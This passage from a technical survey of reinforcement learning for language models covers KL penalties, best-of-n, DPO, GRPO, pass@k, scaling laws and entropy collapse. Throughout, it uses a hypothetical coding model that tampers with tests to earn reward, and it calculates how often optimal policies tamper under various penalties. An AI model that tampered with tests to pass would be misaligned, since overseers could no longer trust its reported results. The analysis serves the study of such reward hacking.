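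Soft best-of-n gets closer to π* by choosing one of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its KL error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 with about 27 samples at β = 1 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. Khalaf and colleagues instead draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and keep the best answer. When the rewards are uniformly distributed, this method needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the optimum to reach the same reward.

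Drawing more samples in best-of-n strengthens the optimization only slowly. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives the value of β at which the reweighted optimum resembles best-of-n. This value is about 0.42 standard deviations of the reward for n = 100 and 0.27 for n = 10,000, so a hundred times as many samples reduce the effective penalty by only about a third.

Even so, Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n reached a higher win rate than penalized RL at the same KL divergence. These comparisons commonly used the old formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, so they may have understated its lead. The trained policies must have been some way below the frontier.

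All of this concerns the reward that the method optimizes, which may be an imperfect proxy for true quality. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a suitable n achieves the best possible win rate when the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers accurately. A larger n can still lower true quality. Khalaf and colleagues show that as n grows, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

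### DPO and PPO on the same objective

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for π* to avoid RL in a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β · ln(π*/π_ref) + β · ln Z. The unknown Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO adjusts the policy until these reward differences match human choices between pairs of answers. It needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training.

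"Direct Preference Optimization" compared how well several methods optimized the penalized objective by training GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It did so even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain PPO's shortfall. In 2023, this was strong evidence that PPO could stop well below the highest reward achievable at a given KL divergence, though it came from one small model and one easy task.

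Later comparisons were less favorable to methods that learn from a fixed dataset, as DPO does. Tang and colleagues, citing three studies from 2024, write that such methods generally improve a model less than those that keep sampling from the current policy. Their own experiments suggest how both findings could be true. When they mixed older samples into training, the model gained as much reward per unit of KL divergence as with fresh samples, but it stayed closer to the reference policy after the same number of updates. A method can therefore use its KL divergence efficiently and still end with less reward because it has not moved as far from the reference policy.

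### Weak, shifting and missing penalties

The KL penalty an algorithm implements may differ from the one in its stated objective. GRPO estimates the KL divergence by averaging x − ln x − 1 over sampled tokens, where x is the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the current policy's. But the tokens are sampled from the old policy, not the current one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO omits the weight needed to correct for this, so its gradient is generally not that of the intended objective.

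The omission matters even on the first update, when the two policies are identical and the weight is 1, because the weight's gradient is still missing. If we treat each answer as a single token, the penalty's gradient on that update equals the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has the policies in reverse order. Because this divergence averages over the reference policy's answers, it penalizes the policy for abandoning common answers but hardly at all for making a rare one common. In the coding example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the reversed penalty tampers about 82% of the time instead of 1.6%.

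GRPO also weakens the KL penalty relative to the original reward, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. With pass/fail rewards, DeepSeek's β of 0.04 is equivalent to 0.02 at a success rate of 50% and to about 0.004 at a success rate of 1%.

Some training recipes update the reference policy during training. Zhang and colleagues do this periodically so that the policy can move far from its starting point. If each round reached its optimum exactly, k rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(k · r/β), the same as one round with a penalty of β/k. Five such rounds at β = 0.1 would end at the optimum for β = 0.02, where the coding model nearly always tampers.

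Other recipes make the penalty tiny or, as is common in training for reasoning, drop it. A penalty of β = 0.001, as in the main experiment by Tang and colleagues, barely changes the optimum. With pass/fail rewards, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are e^1000 times the reference model's, so it is practically always correct unless the reference model's chance of success is below about 10^−434. Small penalties can still affect a finite run. When Tang and colleagues varied β, stronger penalties slowed progress but produced more reward per unit of KL divergence, while removing the penalty made training on old samples severely unstable.

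Without a penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point, and the optimal policy in the coding example again tampers every time. The training process itself holds the policy back, through clipping, groups that yield no gradient, and the limited number of updates.

If natural policy gradient is run with a separate logit for each answer and exact gradients, stopping early gives the same policy as maximizing the reward with a KL penalty. The policy after time t is proportional to π_ref · exp(t · r), where t is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, and this is the penalized optimum with β = 1/t. A coding model trained this way would tamper 1.6% of the time at t = 10, about half the time at t = 20 and almost always at t = 50.

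PPO, GRPO and plain policy gradient follow different paths, so this conversion between training time and β does not apply directly to them. But in an unpenalized run, the length of training and the size of the updates still largely determine how far the policy moves from its starting point, which β would otherwise limit.

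## Can a language model learn what it almost never samples?

RL can reinforce only the answers that a model samples during training, so the number of answers sampled limits what a run can discover. For example, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 steps used 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of 8,192 answers per step and about 1.6 million in the whole run.

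### How often a rare behavior appears

If a behavior has a fixed probability p in each answer, its chance of appearing at least once in N answers is 1 − (1−p)^N.

| Probability per answer | Expected appearances in 1.6 million answers | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one in 34 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16,384 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 164 | almost 100% | 0.3% |
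| 1 in 1 million | 1.6 | 81% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.16 | 15% | 0.0003% |

The last column applies to a solution that works for only one problem. The run drew 102,400 prompts from 48,000 problems, so each problem came up about twice and received about 34 answers. A general habit, such as tampering with tests, could appear in any of the run's 1.6 million answers. RL is therefore much more likely to discover a trick that works on every problem than a rare solution to a single hard one.

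In the coding example, one answer in 10,000 involves tampering, so tampering would appear about 0.8 times per step. A run of this size would almost certainly sample it within the first ten steps. But a few early samples may not be enough for the model to learn it. Even with exact gradients, honest solutions displaced tampering until its probability fell to about 0.4 in a million. At that rate, 1.6 million answers would have about an even chance of including any tampering.

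### No successes and almost none

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested how few successes RL needs. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string left by one position, and the other adds three to the first digit, modulo ten. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds, and an answer earned a reward only if every step was correct.

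Qu first trained three small models on the two operations separately until they performed each one almost perfectly. Qu then trained some copies of the models on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Every copy then received the same 150 GRPO updates. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after RL.

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
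| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |

Without combined examples, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. RL left two of them at zero, but Gemma reached 48%. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before RL began. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start learning, even though all 9,600 of Gemma's earlier attempts at the test problems had failed.

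The task is unusually favorable to RL in one respect, because the same two operations solve every problem, so a success on one prompt helps with all the others. Rare successes on mathematics problems, by contrast, may each depend on a different idea. The two models that stayed at zero could carry out every step of a solution but never produced a complete one, so RL had nothing to reinforce.

### The pass@k dispute

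*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that it is still disputed whether RL takes larger models beyond what they could already do. Most of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per answer, its pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RL models did better at k = 1, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL version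 by about 9 points at k = 128. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. The starting models also assigned reasonably high probability to the RL models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, an effect often called sharpening.

Lucky guesses cannot fully explain why the starting models overtake the RL models at large k. Guessing can work on the AIME mathematics competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The starting models also overtook the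 RL models on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Some of the coverage lost after RL might return with unrestricted sampling. Yue and colleagues sampled with top-p 0.95, which keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 96%, the alternatives can never appear, however large k is. RL tends to make models more certain of their next token, so this setting could remove more solutions from an RL model than from its starting model.

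Even a perfect measurement of pass@k would not show whether a solution is new. The next table gives the scores of three hypothetical models on the same benchmark.

| Chance of success per answer | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.01% on every problem | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| B: 1% on every problem | 1% | 92% |
| C: 90% on half the problems, 0.01% on the rest | 45% | 51% |

If RL turned model B into model C, pass@256 would fall by 41 points, which would look like sharpening, while turning A into B would raise it by 90 points and look like a large expansion of abilities. In both cases, the model before RL could already solve every problem with some small probability, as any softmax policy can, so in practice a "new" ability has to mean one that was too rare to find within a given number of samples.

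That number matters because training draws far more samples than a typical test. If a model fails a problem in all 256 attempts, its chance of success could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). RL could often learn from behavior much rarer than that, especially if the behavior works on many prompts. So pass@256 can rise even if RL reinforces only what it samples.

Pass@k is more informative about how much of a model's existing ability RL has made reliable. Yue and colleagues subtracted an RL-trained model's pass@1 from its starting model's pass@256. The difference was large for all six algorithms they tested, including PPO and GRPO, and varied little between them. This difference resembles Berseth's learning gap, since both compare typical performance with the best of many samples. However, Yue and colleagues measured it on problems that the model never trained on,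 so some of it may be a failure to generalize.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most RL results for language models report pass@1, and several kinds of change can raise it. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. Yang generated eight answers per problem under fixed limits on length, and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

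- Finishing is the gain from giving an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once an answer is finished.
- Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight finished answers, minus the starting model's score on problems that the RL model got wrong in all eight.

For example, suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers before RL and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL it finishes 80% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 48%. If reach is zero, Yang's formula attributes 12 points of the 18-point gain to finishing (0.20 × 0.60) and 6 points to reliability (0.60 × 0.10).

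At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing responses within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of that gain was available without RL, by raising the token limit. On the problems where RL had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the RL models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

A fairer test gives each pair the token limit that the RL model had during training. In four pairs, the starting model often ran out of tokens at that limit. The table shows the average gains on physics problems.

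| Pairs | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model often ran out of tokens (4 pairs) | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Starting model usually finished (16 pairs) | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Reach averaged only 0.3 points and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Subtracting the starting model's exclusive successes matters because, at a limit of 16,000 tokens, only the RL model solved the physics problem in 392 cases, while only the starting model solved it in 457.

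Yang then checked 144 of the problems that only the RL model had solved. The starting model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of them and solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 stopped being exclusive successes when Yang generated fresh answers, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, leaving three that only the RL model had solved. Yang checked the other 23 problems without additional attempts and found two more, for a total of five out of 144.

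The reliability gains also seem to come from steps that the starting models could already produce. Yang took problems that a starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and had a language model identify the step that made the RL model's answer right. In all 26 cases with a clear decisive step, that step also appeared in the starting model's other answers. In 17 of them, the starting model's wrong answers stated the step but failed to carry it through.

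The small figure for reach depends partly on how Yang defines it. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves at least one of its eight answers unfinished, Yang counts any gain on that problem as finishing or reliability rather than reach. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain in pairs where the starting model usually finished and a third in the others. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model trained for 3,000 steps, but reach would stay at or below about 2 points for the other models Yang checked.

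### When coverage grows

Some RL models solve more problems than their starting models even when both get many attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training can have this effect, mostly where the starting model is weak. Yang's results offer limited support. ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five exclusive successes that held up when checked, but across 16 models the number of training steps correlated only weakly (0.13) with a stricter measure of reach.

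In Cheng and colleagues' own 200-step run, pass@1024 rose on some tasks and fell on others. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that was not part of the mathematics training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems used for training changed whether coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, rose or fell.

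The team also compared how the model solved 240 problems before and after RL, using 16 answers per problem from each version. The average number of distinct approaches per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same problem. In one programming problem, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's answers used a faster binary search.

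Sixteen answers are too few to show that an approach is new, since an approach the model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples. Cheng and colleagues themselves attribute the results to shifts among strategies the model already had.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show the clearest expansion in a single task. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model, first on examples and then with RL, to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. The table compares the two stages on 300 test problems.

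| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| pass@256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Solved only by this version within 256 attempts | 1 problem | 33 problems |

The RL model stayed ahead at every k from 1 to 256. Its pass@8 of 88.2% was higher than the earlier version's pass@256. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, partly because the RL model had few problems left to solve. With more attempts, the earlier version might have solved some of the 33 problems, so its chance of solving them may have been very low rather than zero.

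This result conflicts less with the findings of Yue and colleagues than it may seem to. The model used as the starting point in the table had already learned the format and methods from 19,492 examples, while the original model solved only 14.3% of the problems in four attempts. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to repair failed answers using error messages, which provide more information than a reward. The automatic acceptance test was imperfect too, since human experts agreed with 90 of 100 sampled specifications that it had accepted.

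The model's success rate before RL explains much of the disagreement. If a model can already solve nearly every problem in 1,024 attempts, RL has little room to increase coverage but can easily reduce it by making rare solutions rarer. If successes are uncommon but frequent enough to appear in training, RL can make many more problems solvable within the same number of attempts. If there are no successes, as in two of Qu's models, RL may achieve nothing.

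Earlier training on demonstrations can also affect whether RL raises or lowers pass@k. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose when RL was applied directly to a checkpoint from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. When the model first learned from correct solutions to the same problems, pass@32 rose during that stage and then fell slightly during RL. The demonstrations had already provided much of the coverage that would otherwise have had to come from RL.

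### The same network with better instruction

If supervised training on demonstrations gives a network a much higher reward than RL does, the network was capable of a better policy than RL found. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) made this comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to diagnose faults in AI model training from configurations and logs, and a program graded each diagnosis from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

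| Training | Mean reward on 200 hard test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| 60 steps of GRPO | 0.325 |
| Supervised training on 1,200 correct answers | 0.828 |
| Supervised training, then 60 steps of GRPO | 0.830 |

GRPO alone therefore ended at least 0.50 below what the same network could achieve on these problems. Its suboptimality gap may be larger, since the supervised model was not perfect either. Unlike the pass@k comparisons, this bound does not depend on assuming that the network can do no better than the starting model's best samples.

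The run was very short, however. It used 7,680 answers, less than 0.5% of the number in the run by Cheng and colleagues, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Sagtani and Garg also used a low learning rate and only one random seed. Their demonstrations came from the program that generated the problems, so they were always correct. The experiment shows that a much better policy existed, but a longer run might have come much closer to it.

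It also doesn't show how much of the gap was due to exploration, which depends on how good the best sampled answers were. The grader gave partial credit, so GRPO could often distinguish better answers from worse ones even when none was completely successful.

In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, both RL and supervised training continued until performance stopped improving, which partly addresses the objection about length. On GSM8K, RL from all but the earliest checkpoints had a higher pass@1 than supervised training. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL improved on the starting model by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with supervised training. Both methods started from the same network, so lack of capacity cannot explain the shortfall on MATH. A more likely cause is that RL had too few correct answers to learn from.

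Wang and colleagues found that RL after good demonstrations raised pass@1 by 47 points, whereas Sagtani and Garg's last row might suggest that RL adds little at that stage. The remaining errors may explain the difference. After supervised training, Sagtani and Garg's model got the same score in all three test attempts on 95 of the 160 hard problems it had not mastered, and GRPO gets no signal from identical scores. The model in *AUXSPEC* still had varied results after its demonstrations, including occasional successes on most problems, so RL had much more signal to learn from.

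### Making rare solutions easier to find

Drawing more answers per prompt is the simplest remedy, but it may not raise the final score. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* compared 5 and 64 answers per prompt, including on problems where the starting model was right in at most 8 of 64 attempts. The model learned more from each problem with 64 answers, but both settings usually reached similar final accuracy. Five attempts could still produce a correct answer to many of these problems, so the comparison does not cover problems where only one in 10,000 answers is correct.

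A few demonstrations can help more if they target problems that the model cannot solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined them with a curriculum, a plan for which problems to train on and when:

1. Draw 256 answers to each problem to find out how many attempts the model needs.
2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve in 256.
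3. Train the model on solutions to these problems written by a stronger model, called the teacher.
4. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes enough successes to provide a signal.
5. Repeat the process with the improved model, for three rounds in total.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The solutions came from outside the model, so the gain is evidence that RL can build on solutions it is given, but not that it would have found them by itself. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions could expand coverage where RL did not.

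Hints are a weaker form of help. Yang's 20 models included QuestA, trained with part of a correct solution in every prompt, and KnowRL, trained with hints in about four out of five prompts. Their reach was at most 1.8 points. On the harder set of physics problems, they had the highest reach of the 20 models, but they also had training problems in common, which may have mattered more than the hints.

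Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, with hints in the prompt about how to set up the calculation. The hints made the model state the correct setup much more often during training. On new problems without hints, it scored only 1 point higher than with ordinary RL, a difference that could be due to chance. Including complete solutions from a teacher lowered the score by 5 points. These runs lasted at most 60 updates and mostly used one seed each, so they do not show whether hints would help in longer training.

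Repeated practice had a similarly narrow effect. When Yang trained the model repeatedly on the same 60 hard problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but its performance on 293 other hard problems did not improve. Extra attempts can make a model more reliable at finding a rare solution without teaching it anything that helps with other problems.

Exploration bonuses are meant to produce more varied answers without outside help, but adding one directly to the reward backfired for Punjwani and Goldblum. Such a bonus can favor an unusual answer once the model has sampled it, but most unusual answers are wrong. Evolution strategies instead vary the network itself, making random changes to its parameters and favoring the changes that earn more reward. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they preserve broader coverage than GRPO.

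Partial credit can give a model a signal to learn from before its first complete success. Wang and colleagues gave specifications and programs a higher reward for passing more stages of a check, with a few exceptions to discourage cheating. For the 27-billion-parameter model, 37% of the groups of attempted specifications contained no complete success. A pass/fail reward would have given no signal in these groups, but the graded reward distinguished between answers in 88% of them.

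With partial credit, though, a model may keep producing second-best answers if it rarely samples better ones. Wang and colleagues gave correct but slow programs half the full reward. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the share of correct programs that were slow first rose to 67%, then fell to 0.4% as the model sampled fast ones often enough for training to favor them. A 9-billion-parameter model found fast programs less often, and 30% of its correct programs were still slow when training ended.

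## Does more training compute close the gap?

Training for longer is the simplest response to a run that falls short of the best policy. To estimate how much this would help, researchers have looked for curves that predict later performance from the early part of a run.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Their formula gives the expected reward R after an amount of compute C:

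R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the reward before training, and A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The midpoint C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent B measures efficiency, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. Late in training, the remaining distance A − R shrinks in proportion to 1/C^B. With B = 1, halving that distance takes twice as much compute, the same slow rate as plain policy gradient in the two-action problem.

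Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which made them more stable. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half.

Under this law, an early lead can be misleading. The next table compares two invented recipes that both start at a reward of 0.30.

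| GPU-hours | Recipe X (A = 0.50, B = 1.5, midpoint 1,000) | Recipe Y (A = 0.65, B = 1, midpoint 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.370 |
| 2,000 | 0.448 | 0.417 |
| 4,000 | 0.478 | 0.475 |
| 16,000 | 0.497 | 0.580 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.637 |

Recipe X leads for the first 4,000 GPU-hours because its midpoint comes earlier. An engineer who compared the two after 2,000 GPU-hours would choose X and finish the full run 0.14 lower than with the other recipe. Khatri and colleagues report that some real methods also looked better at small budgets but worse when extrapolated to large ones.

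### What the ceiling measures

Each recipe, meaning a particular algorithm, network and set of training problems, has its own asymptote A. When the reward is a pass rate, its maximum is 1, but the best recipe in the study, ScaleRL, has an asymptote of 0.61.

A recipe's ceiling can be lower than what the network could reach. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the network calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratios in the surrogate objective. Using 32-bit numbers for the network's last layer in both programs reduces the mismatch, and this raised the extrapolated ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. If both extrapolations are right, the old recipe would have left the model 0.09 below a level the same network could reach, even with unlimited compute.

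The loss function also changed the asymptote. CISPO, the loss used in ScaleRL, caps a token's weight but keeps its gradient, which PPO's clipping removes. It had a much higher asymptote than DAPO's clipped loss. Other choices, such as the order of the problems and penalties on length, mainly affected how fast a run approached its asymptote. Dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, performed about as well as not dividing them, so the uneven weighting of prompts that this division causes seems to matter little in practice.

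Poor optimization may not explain the whole gap between 0.61 and 1. The pass rate is measured on held-out problems, so some of the shortfall is a failure to generalize, and a network of this size may be unable to solve every problem.

A fitted asymptote can also miss a later rise. In the coding example with exact gradients, a sigmoid fitted to the first thousand time units would put A at about 0.6, the height of the plateau, although the curve eventually approaches 1.0.

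### A curve without a ceiling

Many runs end before any ceiling is visible. A simpler, log-linear law may describe them just as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b · ln(C / C_ref)

Each doubling of compute adds b · ln 2 to the pass rate, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. This law cannot hold forever, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1.

Cheng and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, one trained on mathematics alone and one that added programming problems. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps and diverged only afterward. For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid gives AIME 2024 scores of 32.8% at 3,300 GPU-hours and 34.6% at 6,600, while the log-linear curve gives 33.1% and 37.0%.

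Neither law was more accurate for both runs. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast than to the sigmoid forecast. The mixed run leveled off as the sigmoid predicts on two mathematics benchmarks and a planning benchmark, and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning.

Doubling the compute is a weak test, though, because the two forecasts at 6,600 GPU-hours differ by less than one of AIME 2024's 30 problems. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of training, both laws closely approximate the reward over a short enough period. A good fit to past scores is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

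The fitted asymptotes were correspondingly unstable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mixed run's asymptote A was 0.485 when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 when it was measured in training steps. For the mathematics run, the estimates on two benchmarks reached 1.0, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed.

The same network scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 after supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, which gives these forecasts a target. It scored 33.1% after 200 steps of RL on mathematics and 46.2% after 200 steps on the mixture. Both fitted sigmoids level off well below 63%, which implies that neither run would ever reach it. The log-linear curves reach it at about 650,000 GPU-hours for the mathematics run and 27,000 for the mixed run. Such distant extrapolations are unreliable, but they suggest that RL on better training data could reach the target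 with far less compute than longer training on the same data.

### How entropy collapse ends learning

The scaling curves describe a slowdown without explaining it. One common cause is entropy collapse, which develops in four steps:

1. Training raises the probability of choices that earned more than average.
2. Many of these are choices that the model already favored, so its probabilities become more concentrated and entropy falls.
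3. Alternatives appear less often in the samples. If the probability of a different approach drops from 5% to 0.5%, the share of 16-answer groups that contain it drops from 56% to 8%.
4. The answers in each group become alike and tend to earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and learning stops.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived the condition for the second step. If the gradients for different actions do not overlap, the change in entropy from one small update is approximately proportional to:

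−E[ A(a) · (ln π(a) − average of ln π) · π(a) ]

Entropy falls when likely actions have positive advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. In the coding example, careless solutions are more common than honest ones at first, so rewarding honest solutions evens out the probabilities and raises entropy from 0.61 to about 0.69. Entropy then falls to about 0.06 as honest solutions reach 99%.

Low entropy is harmful only when a policy reaches it before finding the best behavior. A policy that always takes the best action also has zero entropy.

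Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found an empirical relation between reward R and entropy H in runs that took no special measures to preserve entropy:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Under this relation, reward rises only as entropy falls, and it reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. For example, a run that scored 40% at an entropy of 0.6 and 50% at an entropy of 0.2 would reach about 54% at zero entropy.

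At least one very large run did not follow this pattern. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 501 billion parameters on reasoning, programming and other tasks. The average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which estimates entropy, rose from 0.37 to 0.50 while benchmark scores improved. It rose from 0.63 to 0.69 in the model's reasoning and fell from 0.25 to 0.06 in its final answers. Because the overall rise is larger than the rise within reasoning, reasoning probably made up a growing share of the output. The mixture of tasks also changed five times, which complicates the comparison. Even so, reward can evidently improve for a long time without using up the entropy in a model's reasoning.

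### Slowing the collapse

PPO's clipping limits how fast entropy can change. Petrenko and colleagues proved that training on one batch leaves the entropy in each state between (1 − ε_low) and (1 + ε_high) times its old value, if every probability ratio stays within the clipping range. With ε_low and ε_high both set to 0.2, entropy can fall by at most 20% per batch.

That bound is too loose to prevent a collapse, because ten batches could still remove 89% of the entropy. Real collapses can be much slower. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, logged one in a small model that answers questions with a search engine. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, an average of 0.4% per step, and learning stalled. Verma warns that such a run doesn't crash, so it can appear healthy after it has stopped improving.

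Verma then tried three remedies:

- An entropy bonus had no stable setting. A small one did not stop the collapse, and a large one made the model's output incoherent.
- Raising only the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, gave rare tokens more room to grow. Entropy lasted longer but still collapsed.
- Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, looks for tokens whose probability and advantage are both unusually high, which are the ones that drive the collapse. It blocks the update on a very small share of them, 0.02% in this run. Together with the higher clipping limit, it kept entropy in a stable range, and the run reached its best validation score at step 750.

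These were small runs on one task, and other experiments gave different results. Petrenko and colleagues found that limits of 0.2 below and 0.28 above were enough to stabilize entropy. Numerical precision may explain some of the disagreement. They show that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits makes the ratio r slightly too large on average. Tokens that are gaining probability then reach the upper limit too early, and tokens that are losing it reach the lower limit too late. Both errors speed up the collapse and partly cancel the benefit of a higher upper limit.

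They also report that a checkpoint's test accuracy correlates with the policy's total entropy over the run so far. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both tend to grow with the length of training. Better evidence comes from experiments in which they adjusted either the advantages or the clipping limits to hold entropy near a target. These versions had the best results among methods that reuse older samples, and the resulting models remained easier to train on new tasks. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps ended with similar accuracy, which fits the idea that entropy is useful mainly while there is still something to discover.

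### Restarting from before the collapse

A collapsed run can sometimes improve again if training resumes from an earlier checkpoint. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a 9-billion-parameter model that searches the web to answer questions about images and text. One attempt can involve 75 rounds of tool use, so an early habit can determine which sources the model ever sees.

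When entropy falls sharply while reward stays flat over several consecutive checks, their method restores the model and optimizer from before the collapse (step 20 in this case). It then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus (a weight of 0.005) and a learning rate reduced by a quarter.

Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run had a higher validation score than the original continuation. At step 25, the model answered 42.3% of the questions in BrowseComp-V³, a web-search benchmark, with a limit of 75 tool rounds. With a limit of 50, it scored 35.7%. Because the limit affects the score this much, the 42.3% score cannot be compared with results from shorter searches. It also does not measure how much the restart contributed.

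The restart is still evidence that the network could do better than its first plateau. But the method changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so either could have been responsible. The reported continuation also lasted only five steps, which is too short to rule out the problem Verma had with entropy bonuses, since that developed over hundreds of steps.

### Forecasting gains from the spread of rewards

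Entropy is an indirect measure of how much a model can still learn. A model may fail a hard problem in 16 different ways, in which case its entropy is high but GRPO has nothing to learn from. Reflection instead relates progress to σ_R, the standard deviation of rewards within a group:

dR/dt = κη · σ_R

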